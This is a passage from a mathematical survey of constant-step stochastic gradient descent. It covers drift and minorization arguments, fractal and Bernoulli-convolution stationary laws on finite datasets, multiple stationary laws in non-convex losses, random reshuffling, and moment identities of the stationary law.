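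Suppose that V(θ) + V(θ′) is above R. After one step, the drift condition bounds the mean distance by 2 + wλ(V(θ) + V(θ′)) + 2wK. Since 2K is less than 2K/R times the sum, this is at most

2 + wλ₀(V(θ) + V(θ′)), with λ₀ = λ + 2K/R < 1.

The 2 does not shrink, but the other part of the distance started at wR or more, so the whole distance is multiplied by at most (2 + wRλ₀)/(2 + wR).

If the sum is at most R, both points lie in C and the copies meet with probability α, which reduces the 2 to 2(1 − α). The V part may grow by as much as 2wK. Hairer and Mattingly set w = α₀/K for some α₀ smaller than α, so this growth is at most 2α₀ and cannot cancel the gain of 2α. Every pair of points therefore contracts by at least the larger of the two factors

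1 − α + α₀ and (2 + wRλ₀)/(2 + wR),

both below 1. As with the Wasserstein contraction in the last section, it follows that every run's distribution converges to a single stationary law.

### Drift from dissipativity

For SGD the natural choice is V(θ) = ‖θ‖². When the gradient noise has mean zero, expanding the square of the next iterate gives

E‖θₖ₊₁‖² = ‖θ‖² − 2γ⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ + γ²‖∇f(θ)‖² + γ²E‖noise‖².

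Only the inner product can make this smaller than ‖θ‖². Dissipativity guarantees that it does so far from the origin:

⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ ≥ m‖θ‖² − c for some positive m and c.

Every critical point must then lie within √(c/m) of the origin, but inside that ball the loss can have any number of valleys. If the gradient also grows at most linearly, ‖∇f(θ)‖ ≤ L(1 + ‖θ‖), and the mean squared noise is at most L_ξ(1 + ‖θ‖²), the drift condition holds with

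λ = 1 − 2γm + γ²(2L² + L_ξ) and K = 2γc + γ²(2L² + L_ξ).

For small γ the term −2γm dominates and λ is below 1.

Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, give f(x) = x² + 10 sin x as an example. It has minima near −1.31 and 3.84 and a ridge between them near 1.98. Its derivative is 2x + 10 cos x, so

x f′(x) ≥ 2x² − 10|x| ≥ x² − 25,

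where the last step holds because (|x| − 5)² cannot be negative. Hence m = 1 and c = 25. Take γ = 0.05 and noise of variance 1. The inner product turns x² into at most 0.9x² + 2.5. The squared derivative is at most 8x² + 200, which adds 0.02x² + 0.5, and the noise adds 0.0025. In total

E[xₖ₊₁² | xₖ = x] ≤ 0.92x² + 3.0.

The mean square falls whenever |x| exceeds about 6.1. Starting from x₀ = 100, the mean square drops from 10,000 to below 40 after 100 steps. The bound is loose, since expanding (0.9x − 0.5 cos x)² directly lowers the constant to 2.1, but the theorem only needs a finite constant.

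A limit on how fast the gradient grows is essential. Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems on $\mathbb{R}^d$*, model SGD as an exact gradient step plus Gaussian noise and assume only that ⟨θ, ∇f(θ)⟩ ≥ C₀‖θ‖ when ‖θ‖ is large, so the inward pull is at least C₀. This weaker condition is enough when the gradient is bounded, as in logistic regression on data that no hyperplane separates, and the drift condition then holds with a function V that grows exponentially in ‖θ‖. But they also assert that, under this condition alone, every gradient step reduces ‖θ‖ by a fixed amount when ‖θ‖ is large, and this is false for f(x) = x⁴. With γ = 0.1, gradient descent goes from 3 to −7.8, then to 182, then to about −2.4 million. With a smaller step, gradient descent still diverges from any point with |x| > 1/√(2γ). Gaussian noise will eventually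 carry a run into that region, so the chain has no stationary law for any fixed step size.

Neural networks can have the same problem. Take a two-layer network with one weight per layer, a and b, whose output ab should equal 1, and add weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

f(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2 + 0.005(a² + b²).

This loss is dissipative, with m = 0.01 and c = 1/2, but its gradient is cubic, so it violates the linear growth assumption. Starting from a = b = 5 with γ = 0.1, both weights go to −7, then to 27, and keep growing. Weight decay pulls the weights inward but doesn't prevent this overshoot, so for networks with several layers, linear growth is harder to justify than dissipativity.

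The drift argument also works for some chains other than plain SGD with independent samples. Emmanouilidis and colleagues verify the condition for their once-per-pass chain on shuffled data, although the largest step size they allow shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

### Minorization from a noise density

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, so the next iterate is Gaussian with mean θ − γ∇f(θ). As θ ranges over a bounded set C, the mean stays in a bounded set too. The density at any point y is therefore at least some positive number p(y), its smallest value over all θ in C. The integral of p is α, and p/α is the density of ν.

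Yu and colleagues use the same construction for more general noise. Only part of the noise distribution needs to have a density, as long as that density is bounded below by a positive number, uniformly over bounded sets of θ. If only one step in ten had Gaussian noise, α would be a tenth as large and the proof would still work. The noise may also depend on θ, so some classical results for time series with a fixed noise distribution don't apply.

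Their Proposition 2.1 combines the pieces. Assume that the gradient grows at most linearly, the loss is dissipative, the noise has mean zero and the density component just described, and its mean square grows at most quadratically. Assume also that

γ < (m − √max(m² − s, 0))/s, where s = 3L² + L_ξ.

SGD then has a unique stationary law with finite second moment. For every function φ that grows at most linearly there are constants κ and ρ < 1, both depending on γ, such that

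|E φ(θₖ) − ∫φ dπᵧ| ≤ κρᵏ(1 + ‖θ₀‖²).

The theorem allows a non-smooth loss with any number of local minima. Yu and colleagues then derive a central limit theorem for averages of φ along the run.

The step-size condition can be much stricter than necessary. For x² + 10 sin x, the derivative at 0 is 10, which forces L = 10. With L_ξ = 1, the limit on γ is then 1/301, or about 0.003, and γ = 0.05 is about fifteen times that. But the direct calculation above shows that a drift inequality holds at γ = 0.05, and with Gaussian noise Harris's theorem then gives a unique stationary law. The general condition is stricter because the same L must bound both the gradient near the origin and its growth far away, where it grows only like 2x. In this example, a drift inequality holds for every γ below 1.

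The same method gives the total variation theorem of Merad and Gaïffas for strongly convex losses. Let the average loss have curvature between μ and L, and let the mean squared noise be at most L_σ‖θ − θ*‖² + σ², where θ* is the minimiser. If part of the noise has a positive density and

γ < 2μ/(μ² + max(μL, L_σ)),

then the chain is geometrically ergodic in total variation.

Strong convexity makes the drift condition easy to check because, on average, each step multiplies the squared distance to θ* by the contraction factor (1 − γμ)² + γ²L_σ and adds a constant γ²σ². Unlike the Wasserstein result, this theorem places conditions only on the size of the noise and its density component, and does not require the noise distributions at nearby points to be similar.

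### How good is the rate?

Neither theorem gives a value for ρ. Explicit bounds exist in a literature that runs from a 1959 paper by David Kendall through Peter Baxendale's work on renewal theory to *Yet Another Quantitative Harris Theorem* (2023). At γμ = 0.01, the (γμ)³ bound that Merad and Gaïffas take from this work makes 1 − ρ about 10⁻⁶ instead of the expected 10⁻². At that rate, reducing the distance a hundredfold would take 4.6 million steps instead of about 460.

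General bounds depend on only a few constants, such as λ, K and α, so they have to hold for the worst chain that shares those constants. Better bounds exist for chains with special structure, such as reversible chains, which in their stationary regime look the same run forwards or backwards, and chains that preserve an ordering of their states. Merad and Gaïffas note that SGD does not in general belong to these classes. They prove the expected rate using Wasserstein distance, but their proof needs strong convexity. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues needs co-coercive gradients, which a non-convex loss cannot have on every sample.

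The Gaussian chain with h = s = 1 and γ = 0.1 shows where the rate bound loses sharpness. With V(θ) = θ², the drift condition holds with equality for λ = 0.81 and K = 0.01. R must exceed 0.105, and R near 0.125 gives the best rate. The next iterates from the two ends of C, at about ±0.35, have means 0.64 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their distributions overlap by α = 0.0015, and the Hairer and Mattingly formula then gives 1 − ρ = 0.00023.

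The theorem also applies to blocks of steps. After 22 steps, runs that started at −1 and 1 have means 0.2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.23, so α is 0.67 even with R = 1. The distance then halves with every block, which corresponds to 1 − ρ = 0.033 per step.

| How the rate is obtained | 1 − ρ | Steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.1 | 44 |
| General bound of order (γμ)³ | 0.001 | about 4,600 |
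| Contraction in d, one step at a time | 0.00023 | about 20,000 |
| Contraction in d, 22 steps at a time | 0.033 | about 140 |

The bound is pessimistic mostly because it requires two copies of the chain to meet in a single small step. Grouping steps into blocks helps in this example because the distribution after 22 steps has a simple formula. There is no such formula for a non-convex loss, and a lower bound on the overlap after many steps is hard to obtain.

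For x² + 10 sin x with γ = 0.05, the single-step bound is too weak to be useful. R must exceed 75, so C stretches from −8.7 to 8.7. The Gaussian noise moves the iterate by about 0.05 per step, while the centres of the next steps from the two ends of C are 15.6 apart, so the overlap α is about 10⁻⁵²⁷⁹. Because α is positive, the theorem applies and the stationary law is unique, but the bound is uninformative for any run that could be carried out in practice. Part of the slowness is real, since runs at this noise level rarely cross the ridge, but we can't determine how much from the bound.

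### Minibatches have no density

Merad and Gaïffas call their noise assumption fairly mild because it only requires some component of the noise to be spread out. Sampling from a finite dataset has no such component. With batch size 1, the next iterate from a given starting point is one of at most n points, and a different starting point gives another set of at most n points. Unless the two sets share a point, the distributions of the next iterate don't overlap and α is zero. Larger batches and longer blocks of steps increase the number of points but keep it finite. The theorems for non-convex losses therefore don't cover sampling from a finite dataset, which is the most common way to train a model, and some finite datasets do give SGD several stationary laws.

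Fresh data can help give the iterate a density. In linear regression with Gaussian features and Gaussian label noise, the gradient on one new example already has a density, whatever the number of parameters. But for a network with a million parameters, a batch of 100 new images with 784 pixels each contains only 78,400 random numbers. If the gradient depends smoothly on these numbers, its possible values have zero volume in the million-dimensional parameter space, and the iterate needs at least 13 steps before it can have a density.

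Some versions of Harris's theorem don't require two copies of the chain to meet exactly. *Asymptotic coupling and a general form of Harris' theorem* (2011) treats chains whose one-step distributions from different starting points don't overlap, and uses couplings that bring the copies together over time to prove that the stationary law is unique. Applying this to SGD still requires finding such a coupling, and using the same minibatches for both copies doesn't provide one when a ridge in the loss separates them.

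The simplest repair is to add noise that has a density. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced as a sampling method, uses the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γg(θₖ, Zₖ₊₁) + √(2γT) ξₖ₊₁,

where ξₖ₊₁ is a standard Gaussian vector and T > 0 is a temperature that sets the strength of the noise. For a finite dataset and batch size 1, the density of the next iterate is an average of n Gaussian bumps and is positive everywhere. Minorization then holds on every bounded set on which the sample gradients are bounded, and a drift condition completes the proof. *Mixing properties of some Markov chains models in random environments* (2025) checks both ingredients for a Langevin-type recursion, with V(θ) = ‖θ‖², even when successive data points depend on each other.

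Gaussian noise also makes a more efficient coupling possible. Li, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Geometric ergodicity of SGLD via reflection coupling*, give both copies the same minibatch but mirror the Gaussian noise of one copy along the line that joins them. Mirroring adds random fluctuations to the gap between the copies, which would change only through the gradients if they shared the same noise. Copies on opposite sides of a ridge can therefore meet by chance, and they stay together once they do.

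Li, Liu and Wang measure the gap with a concave function, one that rises more slowly as the gap grows. The random fluctuation lowers the mean of such a function even though it does not shrink the gap on average. Suppose a gap of 1 becomes 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Its mean is still 1, but the mean of its square root falls from 1 to 0.97. With a suitable concave function, this decrease outweighs the separation that the ridge causes.

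They assume that the average loss is strongly convex outside some ball and that the gradient on every minibatch changes at a rate of at most L. A single minibatch may lack the inward pull altogether. For small enough steps, SGLD has a unique stationary law and

W₁(μₖ, πᵧ) ≤ M e^(−cγk) W₁(μ₀, πᵧ),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance based on the plain average distance moved. The rate per step is proportional to γ, as one would hope, but c can be tiny. Let D be the separation beyond which the average gradient always draws two points together. With L = 1 and T = 1/2, their formula makes c proportional to e^(−4D²), which is about 10⁻⁷ for D = 2 and 10⁻²⁸ for D = 4.

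Adding the noise also changes the algorithm. For γ = 0.05 and T = 1, the Langevin noise has standard deviation 0.32 per step, compared with 0.05 for gradient noise of unit variance, and the ratio grows as γ shrinks. Li, Liu and Wang show that the stationary law lies within a distance of order γ from the distribution with density proportional to e^(−f/T). For small steps, the temperature therefore determines the limit, and the minibatch noise has little influence. Letting T go to zero does not extend the theorem to plain SGD on a finite dataset, because the guaranteed rate also goes to zero.

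## What changes when the dataset is finite?

With a dataset of n points and batch size 1, each SGD step applies one of n fixed maps, θ ↦ θ − γ∇fᵢ(θ), picked at random. This chain is an iterated function system. Mathematicians use such systems to construct fractals, and the stationary law of SGD can also be a fractal. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2021) treats minibatch SGD the same way, splitting the dataset into n/b fixed batches of size b, which gives n/b maps.

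With batch size 1 and a dataset of n points, the next iterate has at most n possible values given the current one, so the density argument of the last section does not apply. The chain may still converge in a weaker distance, but it may have several stationary laws if the loss is non-convex.

### A stationary law on a Cantor set

Take two examples with losses f₁(θ) = (θ − 1)² and f₂(θ) = (θ + 1)². Their average is θ² plus a constant, with its minimum at 0. For γ = 1/3 the two maps are

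θ ↦ θ/3 + 2/3 and θ ↦ θ/3 − 2/3.

The first map shrinks the interval [−1, 1] onto [1/3, 1] and the second shrinks it onto [−1, −1/3], so an iterate that starts in [−1, 1] cannot be in the middle third after one step. After two steps it cannot be in the middle third of either remaining piece, and so on. After k steps it must be in one of 2ᵏ intervals with a total length of 2(2/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero. The points that remain in the limit form a Cantor set.

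The stationary law gives each of the 2ᵏ intervals probability 2⁻ᵏ, so it has no atoms. It is singular, meaning that it also has no density, because all its probability lies on a set of length zero. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1/2, the same as for a Gaussian chain with the same curvature and noise variance. But the Gaussian law is densest at the minimiser, while this one gives probability zero to everything within 1/3 of it. The iterate's position also encodes the history of the run. The outer third that contains the iterate identifies the last example drawn, and the iterate's position within that third identifies the one before.

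For a run that starts at 0, the total variation distance from the stationary law stays at 1, as it did for the maps A and B earlier. It also stays at 1 if the start is drawn from a smooth distribution, because the iterate then has a density at every step, and a distribution with a density gives the Cantor set probability zero. But the distance between two copies run on the same samples shrinks by a factor of three at every step.

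| Steps | W₂ distance | Kolmogorov distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000012 | 0.00049 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |

The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions is the largest difference in their probabilities for an event of the form θ ≤ x. It excludes the complicated events that keep total variation at 1, and here it halves at every step.

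Wasserstein distance is usually the relevant distance for estimating a loss or a prediction, and the last column is harmless there. Shafiei, Shorten and Mareček (2026), in *Shaping of invariant measures of iterated function systems*, use it partly because it can handle mutually singular laws. *Random Function Iterations for Stochastic Fixed Point Problems* (2020) likewise proves that SGD converges in the Prokhorov distance when the sample losses are strongly convex and the steps are small enough.

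Some researchers think the fractal shape matters for learning. *Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties* relates the gap between training and test error to the fractal dimension of the stationary law. In this example, that dimension is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63.

### The step size and the smoothness of the law

For a general step size the two maps are θ ↦ rθ ± 2γ with r = 1 − 2γ. The stationary law is then the distribution of

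2γ(±1 ± r ± r² ± r³ ± …),

where the signs are independent and fair. Up to scale, this is a Bernoulli convolution, as Shirokoff and Zaleski point out. For γ between 1/4 and 1/2 the images of the two maps don't overlap, and the law sits on a Cantor set. At γ = 1/4 they fit together exactly and the law is uniform on [−1, 1]. One might expect every smaller step to give a smooth law, because the images then overlap, but this is false.

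Børge Jessen and Aurel Wintner showed in 1935 that a Bernoulli convolution either has a density or is entirely singular, as *On the Fourier transform of random Bernoulli convolutions* (2025) recounts. Four years later Paul Erdős proved that it is singular for some overlapping ratios, namely those for which 1/r is a Pisot number. A Pisot number is a real number greater than 1 that is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients and leading coefficient 1, whose other roots all lie strictly inside the unit circle. The golden ratio, about 1.618, is one. It corresponds to γ ≈ 0.191, and its reciprocal r satisfies r + r² = 1, so drawing f₂, f₂, f₁ takes the iterate to the same point as drawing f₁, f₁, f₂. *A memorial tribute* (2026), an account of Adriano Garsia's work, attributes the singularity to the large number of such coincidences.

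Singular laws are nevertheless exceptional in the overlapping range. Boris Solomyak proved in 1995 that almost every r between 1/2 and 1 gives a density. Garsia (1962), in *Arithmetic properties of Bernoulli convolutions*, had already found explicit cases. One is r = 1/√2, or γ ≈ 0.146, for which the even and odd powers of r give two independent uniform variables whose sum has a trapezium-shaped density.

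Two recent results extend both lists. In *Strict Hausdorff-dimension drop for Quartic Salem Bernoulli convolutions*, Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove that the law is singular for two ratios that do not come from Pisot numbers, corresponding to γ ≈ 0.2097 and γ ≈ 0.2345. The dimension of the law for the first ratio is at least 1.4 × 10⁻²³ below 1. *On $L^p$ density of self-similar measures and Bernoulli convolutions* (2026) gives the first explicit continuous densities outside Garsia's class, including those for r = 1 − 1/n with n ≥ 588, which correspond to steps below 0.0009.

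This number theory would not show in a training run. A tiny change in γ can turn a singular stationary law into one with a density, but it moves the law only slightly in Wasserstein distance. Even when the stationary law has a density, the iterate's law from a fixed start does not converge to it in total variation, because the iterate has only finitely many possible positions after any number of steps.

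### One stationary law per absorbing region

Every map in the last example contracts. With a non-convex loss, not every map does, so Shirokoff and Zaleski use order instead of contraction. For a single parameter and a small enough step, each SGD map is increasing, so if two runs use the same samples, the one that starts on the left stays on the left.

Their theorem covers any number of parameters if the losses are separable, meaning that each fᵢ is a sum of functions of one parameter each. Every non-zero function in these sums must have a continuous derivative and finitely many critical points, and must tend to infinity in both directions. In each coordinate, the derivatives must have a Lipschitz constant of at most K on the interval from the smallest critical point of any example to the largest, and γ must be below 1/K. No coordinate may have a point that is critical for all the examples.

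With one parameter, an absorbing region is an interval. Inside it, at least one example pushes the iterate left and at least one pushes it right, but no example pushes it outward at either end. Because the maps preserve order, an iterate inside the interval can never jump past an end. With several parameters, the absorbing regions are rectangles, one for each choice of an absorbing interval in every coordinate.

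Shirokoff and Zaleski prove that each rectangle contains at least one local minimum of f and has exactly one stationary law. A run that starts elsewhere in the box of critical points eventually enters a rectangle and stays there. Its distribution converges to a mixture of the stationary laws, weighted by the probabilities of ending up in each rectangle, and these depend on the starting point. The distance from the mixture after k steps is at most

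3(1 − n^(−ℓ))^⌊k/ℓ⌋,

where ℓ is a number of steps that depends on the losses and on γ, and ⌊k/ℓ⌋ is k/ℓ rounded down. In one dimension this is the Kolmogorov distance, and in higher dimensions a relative of it, still weaker than total variation.

The proof uses a splitting condition that Lester Dubins and David Freedman introduced in 1966. The condition requires one map to send the whole interval to the left of some point c and another to send it to the right of c. Two distributions can be compared after one step by the probability that the iterate is at or below x, for each x. If x is at or above c, the first map always puts the iterate at or below x, wherever it was before, and if x is below c, the second map never does. In both cases, one of the n maps contributes nothing to the difference between the two probabilities, so each step multiplies the Kolmogorov distance by at most 1 − 1/n.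 In the Cantor example, n = 2, which gives the rate of 1/2 in the table.

When no single pair of maps splits the interval, two sequences of ℓ draws may still split it, which gives the factor 1 − n^(−ℓ) for every ℓ steps. Shafiei and colleagues observe that splitting depends only on which maps have positive probability. Sampling some examples more often than others therefore changes the stationary law and the rate, but does not affect the law's uniqueness within an absorbing interval.

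Separability is a severe restriction. It rules out neural networks, whose symmetries create invariant sets of another kind, and ordinary linear regression unless each example's features involve only one parameter. Still, the theorem describes exactly how uniqueness fails, which the earlier convergence proofs cannot do.

### Two valleys and the diffusion approximation

Shirokoff and Zaleski apply the theorem to the double well f(x) = (1 − x²)²/4, with minima at −1 and 1 and a ridge at 0. The dataset has two examples,

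f₁(x) = f(x) + λx and f₂(x) = f(x) − λx,

so each step is an exact gradient step plus a push of γλ to the left or right with equal probability.

To cross from the right valley to the left, the iterate has to overcome the gradient, which pulls it back towards 1 with strength x − x³. This pull peaks at 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, when x = 1/√3. If λ is larger than this maximum, a long enough run of draws of f₁ carries the iterate over the ridge, so there is one absorbing interval and one stationary law. If λ is at or below this maximum, no sequence of draws can carry it across, and each valley has its own stationary law.

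For λ = 0.2, the right-hand law lies between 0.879 and 1.088, and the left-hand law is its mirror image. A run that starts at 0.5 always ends up on the right, because both examples push it that way. A run that starts at 0 ends up on either side with probability 1/2, so its limiting law is an equal mixture of the two. The step size affects none of this as long as it stays below 1/K, which is about 0.33 when λ is near the threshold, because a smaller step weakens each push and the gradient's pull by the same factor.

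A common way to study SGD is to replace it by a diffusion, a continuous-time process whose noise is Brownian motion. For this example the diffusion has a single stationary density, proportional to

exp(−(2/(γλ²)) (f(x) + γf′(x)²/4)),

whatever the value of λ. It is positive everywhere, so the diffusion crosses the ridge again and again. The approximation fails because Brownian motion can travel any distance in any length of time, although long moves are very unlikely. SGD noise is bounded: k steps can push the iterate by at most kγλ in total.

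How much this matters in practice depends on the parameters. With λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the density at the ridge is e⁻¹²⁵ times its value at the minima, so the diffusion crosses too rarely for any feasible run to distinguish it from a chain that never crosses. Shirokoff and Zaleski also show the case λ = 0.38 and γ = 0.33, where the exponent is only about −10.5. The standard escape-time formula then predicts that the diffusion crosses roughly once every half a million steps, whereas SGD never crosses, and a simulation could check this difference in seconds.

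Above the threshold, the stationary law is unique, but the guaranteed rate of convergence can be very slow. For λ = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, Shirokoff and Zaleski's bound uses 74 consecutive draws of the same example, which always carry the iterate from one end of the interval past the ridge. The guaranteed factor is therefore 1 − 2⁻⁷⁴ for every 74 steps, and halving the distance would take about 10²⁴ steps. The true rate is faster because many mixed sequences of draws also cross the ridge, but Shirokoff and Zaleski find numerically that convergence slows as λ falls towards the threshold.

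The failure concerns which valleys the run can reach, and a Gaussian description can still be accurate within each valley. Li and Wu (2026) prove this in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation* for losses with finitely many critical points and no vanishing curvature at any of them, under dissipativity, a globally Lipschitz gradient and conditions on the noise variance. For small γ, every stationary law is close to a mixture of narrow Gaussians centred at critical points, even if there are several stationary laws. The W₂ error shrinks faster than √γ, which is the order of the Gaussians' width. The mixture weights depend on the particular stationary law and cannot be found by a local calculation.

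### A global minimum that SGD abandons

The same construction can drive SGD away from the best solution. Shirokoff and Zaleski take

f(x) = 2.84x⁴ − 2.94x⁶ + 0.78x⁸,

with coefficients rounded to two decimals. The global minimum is at 0, there are two worse minima at ±1.35, and ridges at ±1 separate them. The data again push the iterate left or right with strength λ.

The iterate can leave the central valley only if λ exceeds about 1.47, the steepest slope on the valley's sides, and can return from an outer valley only if λ exceeds about 1.85. Between these two values it can leave but not return, so SGD has two stationary laws, one around each of the worse minima, and neither gives any probability to a neighbourhood of 0. Even a run that starts at the global minimum will, with probability 1, eventually leave it and never return.

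| Push λ | Number of stationary laws | Global minimum in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.47 | 3 | Visited only by runs that end up in the central valley |
| Between 1.47 and 1.85 | 2 | Never visited |
| Above 1.85 | 1 | Within reach of every run |

The central minimum is also the flattest of the three, so this is a counterexample to the idea that SGD always ends up in flat minima. The diffusion approximation is badly wrong for the case in the middle row, because it concentrates around 0, the one minimum that SGD permanently leaves.

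Reducing γ delays the outcome but does not change it. With a smaller step, the iterate needs a longer streak of lopsided draws to climb the slope, and such streaks are exponentially rarer. A run with a small step may therefore stay near the global minimum for all of its iterations and end before the long-run result appears.

### When all examples share a minimiser

Shirokoff and Zaleski's theorem requires examples with different critical points. Large models can often fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation and violates this condition. At a shared minimiser θ*, every sample gradient is zero, so there is no gradient noise and SGD stays at θ* once it gets there. The point mass at θ* is therefore a stationary law.

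Under the assumptions of Dieuleveut and colleagues' coupling bound, the point mass at θ* is the only stationary law. One copy in the coupling can start at θ* and stay there, so the other approaches θ* at the guaranteed rate. There is no noise floor, so a constant step size does not reduce final accuracy. With μ = 0.1, L = 1 and γ = 1, the root mean square distance falls to a hundredth of its initial value in 88 steps and then keeps falling at the same rate.

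Models with more parameters than examples usually have many interpolating solutions. Take two parameters a and b and a single example with loss (a + b − 1)²/2. Both parameters receive the same gradient, so a − b never changes. Every point on the line a + b = 1 is a minimiser with its own stationary point mass. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1/2, 1/2), and one from (2, 0) ends at (3/2, −1/2). The chain always converges for small γ, but its limit depends on the starting value of a − b, so it is not ergodic.

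With a large step, the iterate can converge to a shared minimiser in almost every run while its mean squared distance from the minimiser grows without bound. Suppose the two losses are θ²/2 and 21θ²/2, and γ = 0.1. A step on the first loss multiplies θ by 0.9, and a step on the second multiplies it by −1.1, so the second example alone would drive the iterate away from 0. The average of log 0.9 and log 1.1 is about −0.005, which is negative, so the iterate converges to 0 in almost every run. But the mean square of the multiplier is 1.01, so the mean squared distance grows by 1 per cent at every step. After 10,000 steps from θ₀ = 1, the typical distance from 0 is about 10⁻²², while the mean squared distance is about 10⁴³ because of extremely rare runs. The distribution therefore converges to the point mass at 0 in the Prokhorov distance but diverges from it in W₂.

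Shirokoff and Zaleski also consider critical points that are minima for some examples and maxima for others. They note that a point mass at such a point is always stationary, but that general conditions for convergence to the point are more subtle.

### Shuffling the data

Most deep learning software uses random reshuffling instead of sampling with replacement. It draws a random order at the start of every epoch, a full pass through the data, and uses each example once. Observing the chain once per epoch gives a time-homogeneous chain, which is another iterated function system with up to n! maps, one for each order of the examples.

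Shuffling cuts the noise because the gradients at the minimiser sum to zero over the whole dataset. *A Shadow Sequence Technique for Last-Iterate Convergence Analysis of the Random Reshuffling* (2026) gives the exact calculation for the sum of p such gradients drawn without replacement. If σ² is their mean squared size, the sum has mean squared size

p(n − p)σ²/(n − 1),

compared with pσ² with replacement. For n = 1,000, this is 250σ² instead of 500σ² halfway through the epoch and 0 instead of 1,000σ² at the end. The cancellation in an actual epoch is not perfect, because the parameters move between one gradient and the next.

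In the example with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², an epoch has two steps and the per-epoch maps are

θ ↦ (1 − 2γ)²θ ± 4γ².

The noise per epoch is now of order γ² instead of γ. For γ = 0.01, the iterate at the end of an epoch has standard deviation 0.0014, compared with 0.10 for sampling with replacement. Halfway through an epoch the standard deviation is 0.02, so stopping a run one step early makes it about fourteen times larger. At γ = 1/3, the per-epoch law is again supported on a Cantor set, now between −1/2 and 1/2.

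Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove ergodicity in total variation for a version of the algorithm that adds a little Gaussian noise to the gradients. The kernel for one epoch is then an average of n! Gaussian densities, and ergodicity follows from drift and minorization. In their experience the noise makes no practical difference on large datasets, but the total variation result depends on it. For strongly convex problems in which every map contracts, Wasserstein convergence needs no added noise, since any composition of contractions is a contraction.

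The assumptions allow some non-convexity. The gradient of each example must be Lipschitz, and the average loss must be dissipative with constants m and c, as in the last section, but with distances measured from some solution θ* rather than the origin. The results also cover problems in which one set of parameters minimises a function and another maximises it. The step size γ may be at most 1/(3nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the largest Lipschitz constant, and a second condition can lower this limit further. For 50,000 examples and L = 1, γ must be below 0.000007. The mean squared distance from θ* then shrinks by a factor of 1 − γnm/2 per epoch until it reaches a floor.

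For c = 0 and bounded fourth moments of the gradients at θ*, Emmanouilidis and colleagues state that the mean squared error is of order γ², compared with γ for sampling with replacement. They give the stationary bias, the gap between the mean of the stationary law and θ*, as Cγ plus a term of order γ³, with the same constant C as for sampling with replacement. They also state that Richardson–Romberg extrapolation reduces the bias to order γ³. This method takes twice the result of a run with step γ minus the result of a run with step 2γ, so that the terms proportional to γ cancel.

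A small example supports the first result but contradicts the other two. Take f₁(θ) = 3θ²/2 − θ and f₂(θ) = θ²/2 + θ, whose average is θ². With replacement, the stationary mean is exactly 0, since the updates are linear and the average gradient vanishes there. With shuffling, one order of the examples shifts the iterate by −γ² over the epoch and the other by 3γ². The shifts do not cancel, and the stationary mean at the end of an epoch is

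γ/(4 − 3γ) = γ/4 + 3γ²/16 + ….

The Gaussian perturbation has mean zero, so it does not change this. Shuffling therefore creates a first-order bias that sampling with replacement does not have, and the two constants C differ. Shuffling is still far more accurate overall. At γ = 0.05 its bias is 0.013, but its mean squared error without the perturbation is 0.00024, compared with 0.0133 for sampling with replacement.

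The expansion also has a γ² term, which extrapolation with steps γ and 2γ does not remove. The extrapolated bias is −0.0000384 at γ = 0.01 and −0.0000095 at γ = 0.005. This fourfold drop when the step is halved is consistent with a bias of order γ² rather than γ³. Extrapolation is still worthwhile in this example, because at γ = 0.01 the bias is about 66 times smaller than that of the single run.

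## What are the mean, covariance and shape of the stationary law?

For most losses nobody can write the stationary law down. It may even sit on a Cantor set, as it does for the losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)² at a step size of 1/3. Its mean and covariance are much easier to find, and they come from a single identity. If θ is a draw from πᵧ and Z is a fresh sample, then θ − γg(θ, Z) is also a draw from πᵧ. Hence

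E φ(θ − γg(θ, Z)) = E φ(θ)

for every function φ that has a finite mean under πᵧ. Each choice of φ gives one equation about the stationary law.

### Equations from simple test functions

Start with φ(θ) = θ. The identity reduces to E g(θ, Z) = 0, and averaging over the sample first gives

E ∇f(θ) = 0.

The true gradient averages to zero over the stationary law, but it need not be zero at the stationary mean. This difference shifts the mean away from the minimiser.

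Next take the squared distance from the minimiser θ*. Expanding ‖θ − θ* − γg‖² produces the old squared distance, a cross term and a square. The old squared distance cancels against the right-hand side, which leaves

2E⟨θ − θ*, ∇f(θ)⟩ = γE‖g(θ, Z)‖².

The left side measures how strongly the gradient pulls the iterate back, and the right side measures how much each step spreads it out. Physicists call such balances fluctuation-dissipation relations. Because the mean gradient is zero, replacing θ* with any constant vector leaves the left side unchanged, so one can estimate both sides during a run without knowing the minimiser. Sho Yaida proposed using this to tell whether a network in training has become stationary. The relation requires a finite second moment, since otherwise the cancellation subtracts infinity from infinity.

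For the solvable chain, with f(θ) = hθ²/2 and noise variance s², the relation is 2hv = γ(h²v + s²), so the stationary variance is v = γs²/(h(2 − γh)). With h = s = 1 and γ = 0.1, the mean squared true gradient is 0.053 and the noise variance is 1. Noise therefore makes up about 95 per cent of the mean squared sample gradient, even though the iterates are still moving as much as ever.

The same relation gives the excess loss. On any quadratic, ⟨θ − θ*, ∇f(θ)⟩ is twice f(θ) − f(θ*), so

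E f(θ) − f(θ*) = γE‖g(θ, Z)‖²/4.

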